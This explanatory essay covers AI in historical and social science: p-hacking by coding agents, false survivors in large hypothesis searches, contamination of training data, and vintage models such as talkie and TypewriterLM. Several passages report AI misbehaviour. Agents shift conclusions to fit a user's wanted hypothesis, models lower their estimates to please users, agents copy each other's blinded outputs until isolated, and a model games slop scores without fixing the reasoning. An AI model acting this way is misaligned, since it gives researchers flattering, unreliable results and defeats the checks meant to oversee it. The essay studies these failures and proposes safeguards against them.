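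Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex an anti-immigration belief and found no detectable change in their average estimates. This result may differ from Miao and colleagues' because the two teams measured different things. Miao and colleagues had each agent try 100 analyses over ten rounds and choose one to report. The two groups of agents began with nearly identical results, but the gap between them grew over the rounds and grew further when they chose. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses that an agent ran, which would hide a biased choice at the end. They also used different models and compared agents given one belief with agents given none.

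An explicit request had a much larger effect on one of the agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex declared support in 5 runs instead of 3. Claude Code usually did so without having set a rule in advance for what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support.

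More capable models are not necessarily safer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models on simulated data in which hospital prices rose after mergers. The models that estimated the rise most accurately under a neutral prompt were often the ones that lowered their estimates most when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the pattern may have changed.

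### Which checks an AI can run on itself

An AI can safely do much of the calculation. It can work out how strong a confounder would have to be, generate the artificial data for a null model, or repeat an analysis under hundreds of combinations of choices. Other people can rerun its code, and a separate AI reviewer can find technical mistakes. When Gao and Xiao's agents re-analysed ten published studies, the reviewing agents noticed that one agent had mislabelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and that the real effect had contaminated a check for false effects. Either mistake would have produced plausible numbers, and the AI reviewers found both before the human reviewers did.

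An AI that has already seen the results should not choose the tests. It could use those results to pick a negative control that will show no effect, or a null model that makes its finding look unlikely to arise by chance, and the final report might still look sound. Before the analysis begins, someone needs to choose the negative controls, the main measure, the features that the null model must preserve, and the rule for deciding whether the data support the theory.

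Another AI could choose the analyses, as long as it hasn't seen the results. In Gao and Xiao's study of finance papers, one agent fixed the set of analyses and the statistical test before any agent ran the alternatives. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to estimate the effect, and none could read published criticism of the paper it was analysing. People who know the field should still review the choices, because two AIs may overlook the same confounder.

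Instructions alone may not keep results hidden from AI agents. In trial runs for Gao and Xiao's stock market study, agents found and copied one another's output until the researchers isolated them. The secret number in a blind analysis should therefore be stored where the agents can't access it. Researchers need a similar constraint, because they can keep rewording a prompt until they like the answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to running their analysis on the next model released, which they can't have tried yet.

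Even with these precautions, the published results may be in a model's training data. Some of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts recalled the findings of a famous study instead of analysing its data. Disguising an agent's result with a secret number helps here too, because the agent can't then check the result against a published answer it has memorised.

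## What happens when hypotheses become cheap

Long before anyone used AI, evolutionary biologists had more explanations than they could test. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained that their colleagues explained almost every feature of an organism with a story about what natural selection had designed it for. Critics call these *just-so stories*, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how, for example, the leopard got its spots. Gould and Lewontin accepted natural selection, but they objected that such stories are easy to invent and that biologists hardly ever rejected one for lack of evidence.

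For example, a display at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself stand up. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so a theory needs to explain why they shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of the head and hind legs, not because shorter front legs were useful.

When the evidence went against one story, biologists tended to replace it with another of the same kind. They first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, then as symbols of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin thought the new story might well be right, but asked why nobody had considered that some features have no purpose. Biologists also accepted stories merely because they were consistent with natural selection, even though many incompatible stories are consistent with it.

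Their best example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates. Later they attacked much less. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before there are eggs, because he could end up raising another male's chicks. But the males may simply have recognized the same dummy. Barash could have checked by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

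Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates. The team kept Barash's story and suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, so that a male who drove his mate away might not find another. A theory that can be adjusted to fit either result makes both about equally probable, so neither result supports it.

### In defence of storytelling

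Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* accepts that some stories about the past deserve the label "just-so", and that people easily slide from liking a story to believing it. But they think historical scientists can't do without stories, because the links between well-established events often leave no clear trace. They distinguish idle speculation, which leads to no further inquiry, from productive speculation, which shows researchers where to look. Guesses about what a Palaeolithic figurine meant to its maker may be plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could test them.

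A computer model of a walking sauropod was more productive. Building it required guessing at much of the animal's muscle and anatomy, but the model predicted how sauropods walked, and fossil trackways supported the prediction. Without those guesses, nobody would have known that the trackways were relevant.

The same thing happens in human history. In the early 19th century, someone found 78 chessmen on the Scottish island of Lewis, most carved from walrus ivory. The writer Nancy Marie Brown has proposed that Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic craftswoman of the early 13th century, made them. There is no direct evidence for this, but the idea that the chessmen came from Iceland makes other evidence relevant, such as an ivory crozier from the tomb of an Icelandic bishop.

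Currie and Sterelny also argue that good stories are harder to invent than sceptics think. The 1883 eruption destroyed the life on Krakatoa, and in a good story of how life returned, plants must arrive before the animals that ate them. The first arrivals must have lived nearby, had some way to cross the water, and been able to survive on fresh volcanic debris. Historical novelists try hard to meet constraints like these and often fail.

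This is a good defence of telling stories, and it gives a reasonable test for an AI's stories, which is whether they point to evidence that someone can look for. The claim about constraints is less certain, but AI makes it possible to check. Researchers could ask an AI for as many incompatible stories as it can find that satisfy all the known constraints, and have a specialist confirm that they do. The constraints narrow the possibilities a lot if the AI finds only two such stories, but if it finds 200, a story's coherence is very little evidence that it is true.

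### How many false hypotheses survive

Stories that lead to tests bring a different problem, because some false ones will pass. Suppose an AI proposes *N* false hypotheses, and each has a probability *α* of passing any one test by luck. If the tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't make a false hypothesis more likely to pass the next, its chance of passing *k* tests is *α* multiplied by itself *k* times. Adding up this chance for all *N* hypotheses gives:

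**expected number of false survivors = Nαᵏ**

If 10,000 false hypotheses each have a 10 per cent chance of passing each test, about 1,000 survive one test, 100 survive two and one survives four. After six tests the expected number is 0.01, so about one search in a hundred of this size would produce a false survivor.

| False hypotheses | Survive two tests | Survive four tests | Survive six tests | Tests needed to reach 0.01 |
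|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 8 |

Passing two tests is fairly reassuring when a hypothesis is one of ten that a researcher thought of, but almost meaningless when it is one of 10,000 that an AI generated. A reader who sees only the hypothesis that passed can't tell how many others there were, because the evidence for it looks the same either way.

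Suppose a list of 10,000 hypotheses contains exactly one true one. It passes each test 80 per cent of the time, each false one passes 10 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent. A hypothesis that passes four tests then has only a 29 per cent chance of being the true one. If it passes six, the chance is 96 per cent. But the true hypothesis passes all six only 26 per cent of the time, so the most likely result is that nothing survives, which researchers may find hard to accept after such a large search.

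A test counts towards *k* only if it uses *use-novel evidence*, meaning evidence that wasn't used to build the hypotheses. If the AI built its hypotheses to fit a piece of evidence, they will all fit it, so *α* for that test is 1 and the test eliminates none of them. Suppose an AI reads the excavation reports on an abandoned town and produces 10,000 explanations, all consistent with the empty granaries, the shrinking population, the date of the newest pottery and the lack of burned houses. Someone then checks two more facts and reports that the best explanation has passed six tests. Only the last two tests count, and about 100 false explanations would have passed both.

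Tests that share a fault also eliminate fewer false hypotheses than the formula predicts. Suppose every test of the town's abandonment depends on the same radiocarbon dates, and an error in the dates lets 1 per cent of the false hypotheses pass every test. About 100 of the 10,000 will then survive, however many such tests researchers add. This minimum is *N* times the share of hypotheses that the error lets through, so it rises as the AI proposes more. A single test that doesn't rely on radiocarbon would cut the 100 to about 10.

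### Do AI systems reject bad ideas?

All this would matter less if AI systems threw out most of their own bad ideas. The largest study of the subject is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It used 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI extracted the puzzle and the background from each preprint, leaving out its hypotheses, and 26 language models then proposed answers to the puzzles.

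The team invited 112,101 scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on how new it was, how easy it was to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

The AI models hardly ever proposed a *null hypothesis*, which says that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The scientists rarely did either, but every model did so less often, including two systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish null results, and the models can't learn from failed experiments and abandoned ideas that stay in notebooks.

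AI "rarely says no" in this sense, which is not quite the same as failing to reject bad ideas. An AI might never suggest that rainfall had nothing to do with the fate of a town, but still dismiss the drought theory when someone asks about it. The team also had three AI models rate the hypotheses, which gives separate evidence on whether AI rejects bad ideas. The models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a score a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped, so their ratings can't shorten a list of 10,000 hypotheses by much.

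The models did better when they had to choose between two hypotheses. The best of them agreed with the scientists 59 to 61 per cent of the time, while human reviewers of conference papers agree with one another about 61 per cent of the time. But the models' choices were unstable when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

These results have limitations. The scientists' ratings are opinions, and the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in their judgement. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges. AI systems can also reject what is obviously flawed, as the reviewer in Vaid's experiments did, but a false hypothesis about the past may have no visible flaw.

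Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that report no null finding had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The timing suggests that AI contributed, though it may have changed how people word their abstracts more than what they find. In the team's simulation, AI increased the number of studies, which averaged out random errors but not the errors that all the studies shared. Results were best when researchers used AI for part of the research, and for a smaller part in fields that already had many studies. The team chose how much AI would increase the shared errors, so the simulation shows that this kind of harm is possible but not how large it is.

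### Explaining things that never happened

In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. In 2023 a team in South Korea announced that the material LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Theorists quickly proposed plausible explanations for both. The neutrino result came largely from a badly connected cable, and other laboratories found that LK-99 is not a superconductor.

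Working out what a result would imply can help people decide whether to believe it, so these theorists were not being foolish. But their success shows that being able to explain a finding is little evidence that the finding is real. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) proposes a test based on the two cases. Researchers invent a phenomenon and ask an AI to explain it. The phenomenon should be surprising without contradicting basic physics, like LK-99. Because the phenomenon doesn't exist, the AI can't look up the answer.

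Abram intends the test to measure creativity but has not yet run it, and regards a self-consistent explanation as a sign of original reasoning. The main difficulty is marking the answers, because the person or program checking them would have to be at least as capable as the AI and might reward fluent nonsense.

For a historical science, a different version might be more useful. Researchers could mix 100 real findings, all unpublished so that the AI can't recognize them, with 100 invented ones. They would ask the AI to explain each finding but allow it to answer that the finding is probably a mistake. Suppose it gives convincing explanations for 95 of the real findings and 90 of the invented ones. The likelihood ratio is then 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the AI's ability to explain a finding is almost no evidence that the finding is real. If it explained only 10 of the invented ones, the ratio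 would be 9.5.

The test's instructions should not hint at how many findings are false. Abram points out that an AI finds an error in a paper much more easily when it knows there is one than when it is asked to review the paper, since a reviewer must also decide whether anything is wrong. Scientists seem to want an AI that can pass such a test. The four researchers and engineers in quantum science whom Abram quotes all wanted a critical partner, and one complained that AI "believes 100% in what is written".

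### The pressure on reviewers

For now, people do much of the work of rejecting bad ideas. arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. Cosmologists rely heavily on the server, though most of these papers are not about the past.

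Volunteers check submissions to arXiv, and the papers submitted in September 2026 alone led to almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it.

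Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors take up far too much of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles in computer science, required new authors to find an endorser, and threatened to ban for a year anyone who submits AI slop.

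The preprint server capped submissions per author but not the number of authors, and total submissions did not fall, at least at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. This is a fair criticism, because the cap restricts careful authors as much as careless ones. But without the cap, moderators' time would still be scarce and good papers would still have to wait.

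The cap also limits how many papers a person can submit, not how many hypotheses they can test. Someone whose AI has tested 10,000 hypotheses can still submit the two that look most impressive, and in a search that large, those may well be the two that benefited most from chance.

Reviewers have traditionally saved time by being suspicious of papers that look careless. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a similar shortcut could work for AI-written papers. It defines *scientific slop* as a paper whose parts each look plausible but whose reasoning doesn't connect them. The study paired each of 390 AI-generated papers, mostly in computer science, with a human-written paper on a similar problem that a leading conference or journal had accepted.

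They then measured six faults, including sections and figures that the rest of the paper never mentions, sentences copied from earlier sections, claims that nothing leads up to, and results without a single concrete example. The combined score correctly identified the AI paper in 85.9 per cent of the pairs. The best detector based only on how predictable the wording is did so in 68.7 per cent, and AI reviewers given the full text did so in at most 68.5 per cent.

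Human-written papers with higher slop scores also tended to get worse reviews at a major machine learning conference, and the scores distinguished rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. AI could not have written the papers for most of that time, so the measures seem to detect a kind of bad paper, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Moderators would find these measures less useful than the 85.9 per cent suggests, because it is easier to say which of two papers an AI wrote than to judge one paper alone. The measures are also easy to game. When Oh and colleagues told a model to reduce the slop in a paper, it lowered the scores without repairing the reasoning. They had more success with a system that checks every revision against the experimental records. It left a gap between AI and human papers 63 per cent smaller than the gap left by the best ordinary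 revision method.

Papers revised in this way are easier to follow, but good organization is little evidence that a hypothesis is true. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, one can pass its tests by chance, and a well-organized paper can report those tests accurately without mentioning the other 9,999 hypotheses.

### Keeping a record of the search

To judge such a paper, readers need to know *N*, so researchers should report how many hypotheses the AI generated, how many they discarded, and which test eliminated each one. This is easier with AI because software can save every hypothesis automatically, while people forget most of the ideas they reject. The record could also be used as training data. Bao and colleagues think AI will keep neglecting null hypotheses until its training data include records of dead ends, such as failed replications and laboratory notebooks.

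Researchers also need to fix the tests in advance, including what counts as passing. Suppose 20 independent tests are available and a false hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of passing each. If the researchers name four of them beforehand, about 1 of 10,000 false hypotheses will pass all four. If they run all 20 and report only the successes, about 1,300 of the 10,000 will pass at least four. A *registered report* prevents this selective reporting by having a journal review the plan, and agree in principle to publish the study, before anyone knows the result.

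Researchers should therefore demand more evidence as *N* grows. When *α* is 10 per cent, every tenfold increase in *N* requires one more test or a stricter one. A trace that a false hypothesis has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting correctly counts as much as three tests at 10 per cent. Historical scientists will usually have to look for traces like that, because they can't create more evidence whenever they need it.

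If a site offers only three independent tests of the ordinary kind, the table implies that researchers should test no more than ten hypotheses there. The AI can still generate 10,000, as long as researchers choose the ten on other grounds before looking at the test evidence. They may discard the true hypothesis, but they will accept a false one much less often.

Nobody knows *N* exactly, and the recorded number is usually too low. A researcher can delete a conversation, or run ten models and report on one. An AI may consider and drop many ideas before it writes any down. Other teams may also be searching the same data. If 100 teams each test 100 hypotheses, together they have tested 10,000, even though each team accurately recorded 100.

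A search through a thousand near-duplicates of the drought theory is less likely to produce a false survivor than a search through a thousand unrelated theories, because the near-duplicates will mostly pass or fail together. Counting each version separately therefore makes the standard stricter than it needs to be, but this is safer than making it too lenient. It is harder to decide how to handle *α*, which for many traces is little more than a guess.

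Fixing the tests in advance is also no use if the AI's training data already includes the results, as it very likely does for an excavation that archaeologists published decades ago.

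## Predicting evidence the theory was not built on

An explanation can fit the evidence because it is true or because someone shaped it to fit. *Accommodation* means building a hypothesis to fit evidence already in hand. A geologist who finds a sheet of sand in a marsh and proposes a tsunami to explain it has accommodated the sand. The geologist makes a successful *prediction* by then saying that the next marsh along the coast should contain a sheet of the same age, digging there and finding one.

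Such a prediction is about what people will find, even though the tsunami itself may have struck 3,000 years ago. Philosophers also use the term *retrodiction* for working out a past event from later conditions. Astronomers do this when they use the present motions of the Earth and Moon to calculate where an ancient eclipse was visible. They can test the calculation against a Babylonian tablet that records the eclipse, even though the tablet is more than 2,000 years old.

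Old evidence can therefore test a new theory, as long as it is use-novel, meaning it played no part in building the theory. The standard example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein explained it in 1915. General relativity gave the right figure, and it contained no number that Einstein could have adjusted to produce it. However, Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly because it got Mercury's orbit wrong, so the anomaly did play some part in the theory's development.

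The same sand is stronger evidence for a tsunami if the geologist finds it after proposing the hypothesis, because the fit is then more surprising. Someone who already has the evidence and keeps adjusting a hypothesis until it fits is certain to end up with a fit whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for that fit is 1. Suppose instead that the evidence was unknown, and that a true hypothesis would have fitted it 80 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent. The ratio is then 8, which raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 47 per cent.

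Evidence that a hypothesis was built to fit still supports it somewhat if the theorist had little freedom to adjust the hypothesis. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can be made to pass through any two points. If it passes through twenty, the other eighteen support it because they could have fallen elsewhere. A reader who knew exactly how much freedom the theorist had would not need to know which evidence came first. Readers usually can't tell how much freedom there was, and a successful prediction reassures them that nobody adjusted the hypothesis to fit the result.

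### A fish in rocks of the right age

A well-known prediction of this kind in palaeontology led to the fossil *Tiktaalik*. By the 1990s palaeontologists had found fossils of fish with sturdy, limb-like fins in rocks about 385 million years old, and of four-legged animals in rocks about 365 million years old. If the four-legged animals descended from such fish, intermediate forms should have lived between those dates. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and their colleagues therefore looked for rocks about 375 million years old that had formed in shallow rivers, were exposed at the surface, and had not already been searched for fossils.

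A map in a geology textbook led them to the Canadian Arctic, where they started work in 1999. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik* on Ellesmere Island. It had scales, gills and fins like a fish, but it also had a neck and wrist-like bones in its fins.

The team chose the age, kind of rock and region before anyone saw the fossil, so they could not have shaped their theory to fit it. They might easily have found nothing. But an animal with that mixture of features would be very unlikely to turn up in those rocks if fish and four-legged animals were unrelated.

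Part of the reasoning may still have been wrong. In 2010 another team reported what look like the footprints of four-legged animals in Polish rocks more than ten million years older than *Tiktaalik*. Some researchers doubt that such animals made them. If four-legged animals did make them, the move onto land began earlier than Shubin and Daeschler had assumed, and *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of an older group. The fossil would still be excellent evidence that intermediate animals existed, but poor evidence for when they first appeared, because it would have been in the same rocks whether it was an early member of the group or a late survivor.

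### Does historical science need prediction?

Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, argues that scientists judge hypotheses about particular past events mainly by how well they explain the traces those events left, and that prediction is secondary. Scientists often accept such hypotheses without any successful prediction, and they rarely reject one because a prediction failed. Cleland thinks most of these predictions are too vague to be decisive.

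In the dinosaur example, the Alvarezes found the iridium by accident. Cleland says that even now, nobody could predict an iridium layer just from the claim that a meteorite struck. The meteorite might have contained little iridium, later geological processes might have dispersed it, or the samples might be unrepresentative.

Turner replies that Cleland has defined prediction too narrowly, as something that follows logically from a hypothesis and background knowledge. Few claims about the past could meet that standard because, as the philosopher W. B. Gallie had noticed by 1959, historical explanations usually cite causes that were necessary for the outcome but not enough to guarantee it. On Cleland's definition, a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain hasn't predicted rain, and Shubin and Daeschler did not predict *Tiktaalik*.

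Turner has the better definition, though Cleland is right that failed predictions about the past are usually weak evidence. Their positions are closer than they look, because Cleland insists that scientists build their rival hypotheses without the smoking gun they later use to choose between them. A smoking gun is therefore use-novel for those hypotheses, even if nobody predicted it.

Whether evidence is use-novel depends on the hypothesis being tested. Palaeontologists had considered a meteorite before 1980, so the iridium was use-novel evidence for that general idea. But it was not use-novel for the Alvarezes' estimate that the meteorite was about 10 kilometres across, because they had calculated the size partly from the amount of iridium. The crater could test that estimate, and it was about the size such a meteorite would make.

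### When the theorist has read everything

A historian of science can often work out what Shubin or the Alvarezes knew at the time. Doing the same for a language model is much harder, because its training text is enormous and usually only its makers can inspect it. *Contamination* means that a model's training data contain the answer or evidence on which it is later tested. A current model asked where to look for a fish with wrists will very likely suggest river deposits in the Canadian Arctic, because its training data include accounts of *Tiktaalik*, which was found there. Its answer is therefore little evidence that it could have predicted the discovery.

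Even a model that does not recall *Tiktaalik* itself can benefit from its discovery. Since 2006, textbooks have described how animals moved onto land in a way that makes the fossil seem the natural next step, so a model trained on them will tend towards the right answer.

One precaution is to test the theory only on evidence published after the model's training data ends, but the date a company gives for this may be wrong. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from US Federal Reserve documents. The latest ones dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. It is harmless if the data ends earlier than stated, but if it ends later, the model could already have seen the evidence it is supposed to predict. Even an accurate cutoff may not be enough in archaeology, where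 an excavation report published this year may describe finds that a local newspaper covered five years ago.

Another precaution is to restrict what an AI can look up. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, built a system that proposes research directions in machine learning. They gave it no internet access, let it search only papers from before 1 January 2026, and asked it to address problems taken from 277 later papers. This controls what the system can find but not what the underlying model learned in training. The trained version of the system was also trained on 14,500 other papers from after the cutoff. Papers from the same months share ideas, so that version was not really in the position of a researcher working on 1 January 2026.

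### Telling a model to forget

The easiest method is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models. A basic instruction worked 65 to 81 per cent of the time on questions about events, but only 39 to 62 per cent of the time on harder questions, in which the later event was never mentioned but affected the answer.

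Those harder questions matter more here, since someone who asks an AI for a theory doesn't mention the evidence that will later support or refute it. Prompting the models to reason step by step often made them do worse. GPT-4o's success rate on the harder questions fell from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff. The most reliable prompts made a model first give its cutoff and then list relevant facts with their dates. These prompts raised the three models' success rates to between 59 and 70 per cent.

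Asai and colleagues also asked models whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, and told them to answer as if from before each event. With the best prompt, one model answered "no" 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent with the basic instruction. This is limited evidence that later information doesn't affect the model's answers, because a model can deny that the Battle of Waterloo took place and still let the result influence what it says about Napoleon's prospects.

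*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore an outcome with models that had no information about it, and concluded that researchers should not test forecasting on events from before a model's training cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a gap of 52 per cent between the two conditions.

Disguising the question could also help separate working out an answer from remembering it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles that avoid the field's own terms. But a model might still recognise relativity from its equations. The most famous discoveries are probably the hardest to disguise, and they are the ones people most want to use as tests.

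No method removes memory completely, so it helps to measure what remains. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a calendar quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2 per cent a year. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. But models whose training had ended before most of those quarters scored as high as 0.64 because some eras have more growth than others, so a score of 0.64 does not prove memory. Six of seven modern models did better than a set of models whose training data could not have included the answers.

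Memory may also matter less than feared. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate economic growth, any advantage from remembering was too small to detect in their data. This is somewhat reassuring for economists, who get a new growth figure every quarter, but an archaeologist studying one town has no such series, and a model could answer the whole question from a single remembered fact.

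### Language models from the past

A more thorough solution is to train a model that never saw the later evidence. A *vintage language model*, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans, is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model could make genuine predictions about things we already know, so researchers could check them at once.

The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Its makers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Any difference in performance between the two must therefore come from their training text.

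The modern twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two did about equally well on language comprehension and arithmetic. Much of the remaining gap may come from bad scans. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

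Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable the wording of each was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off. This is reasonable evidence that the cutoff mostly worked. It is weaker evidence of talkie's ability to foresee events, because a description may be improbable merely for using words such as "television".

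They also showed talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a small share, all with single lines or slight changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, they gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The test is modest but clean, because nobody in 1930 had written any Python and a computer can grade the answers by running them.

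The vintage model talkie is contaminated, although Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination "by construction". When asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The full-sized version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through a wrongly dated book or a modern introduction to an old one. The makers filtered the text for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

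Training a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used one modern AI to grade its answers and another to converse with it. After this process, an earlier, smaller version responded in bullet-point lists.

### Checking a model against 2,344 events

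Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They then trained it to answer questions using only answers made of words from a source passage written before the cutoff, plus common words such as "the", though a modern AI still wrote some of the questions.

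They then collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Like talkie, TypewriterLM assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff. For a more direct test, they asked several vintage models to explain an event and give its year. They dropped events if the description contained a year or a modern AI could not answer correctly, which left 1,744. The modern AI then graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

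| Model | Training text ends | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The excellent results in the last column may partly reflect poor recall, because a model that recalls few events overall will also recall few later ones. TimeCapsule recalled no later events, but it recalled hardly any earlier ones either. A model's recall of later events is therefore better judged against its recall of earlier ones. TypewriterLM recalled 0.6 per cent of later events and 20.3 per cent of earlier ones. If it recalls leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, about 3 per cent of later events got into its training text. The true figure could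 be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one document and so be harder to recall, or lower, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

The test also misses some leaks. It found no strict leaks in talkie, although the model's makers had already caught it discussing the United Nations. Checking whether the answers sound old-fashioned would not help much either. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) asked two humanities scholars to distinguish their model's writing from real Victorian prose, and both mistook about 40 per cent of the genuine passages for machine text.

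TypewriterLM contained information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an earlier version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to two likely sources, a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library's catalogue dated each volume by the year its series started, so volumes from decades after the cutoff passed the filter.

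This kind of leak is especially worrying for tests of scientific discovery because scientific journals are also long-running series. One misfiled volume from the 1920s could put relativity into the training data of a model that is supposed to stop at 1913. A leak rate well under 1 per cent of historical events therefore does not show that the training data excludes the theory a researcher cares about.

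### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People call this and similar trials the *Einstein test*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version called Machina Mirabilis with a model trained only on text from before 1900. 张 (2026) describes the attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Nature*.

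Hla gave the model observations that physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. He hoped it would arrive at quantum theory and both special and general relativity. One of its answers on the photoelectric effect included the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model did not develop this suggestion, and most of its answers failed because they imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

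It is hard to know how much credit to give the remark about pulses. Newton thought that light was made of particles, and 19th-century books discuss his view at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. The remark also stands out because we know what Einstein said in 1905. A grader who did not know the answer might have passed over it among all the others.

The prompts also helped the model considerably. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and did not know which would overturn their theories, whereas Hla could choose the ones that did. Einstein himself used the lift thought experiment to develop general relativity, so including it in a prompt gives the model part of the discovery. Later knowledge may also have entered through the model's conversational training. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900, Hla's pre-1900 model, learned to answer questions by training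 on text that a modern AI had written freely.

A modern twin, meaning a model of the same size that had read about relativity, would make the vintage model's failures easier to interpret. If the twin also failed to explain the observations, the task would be too hard for any model that small. If the twin succeeded easily, the vintage model's failure would be more informative.

### Can a language model make the leap?

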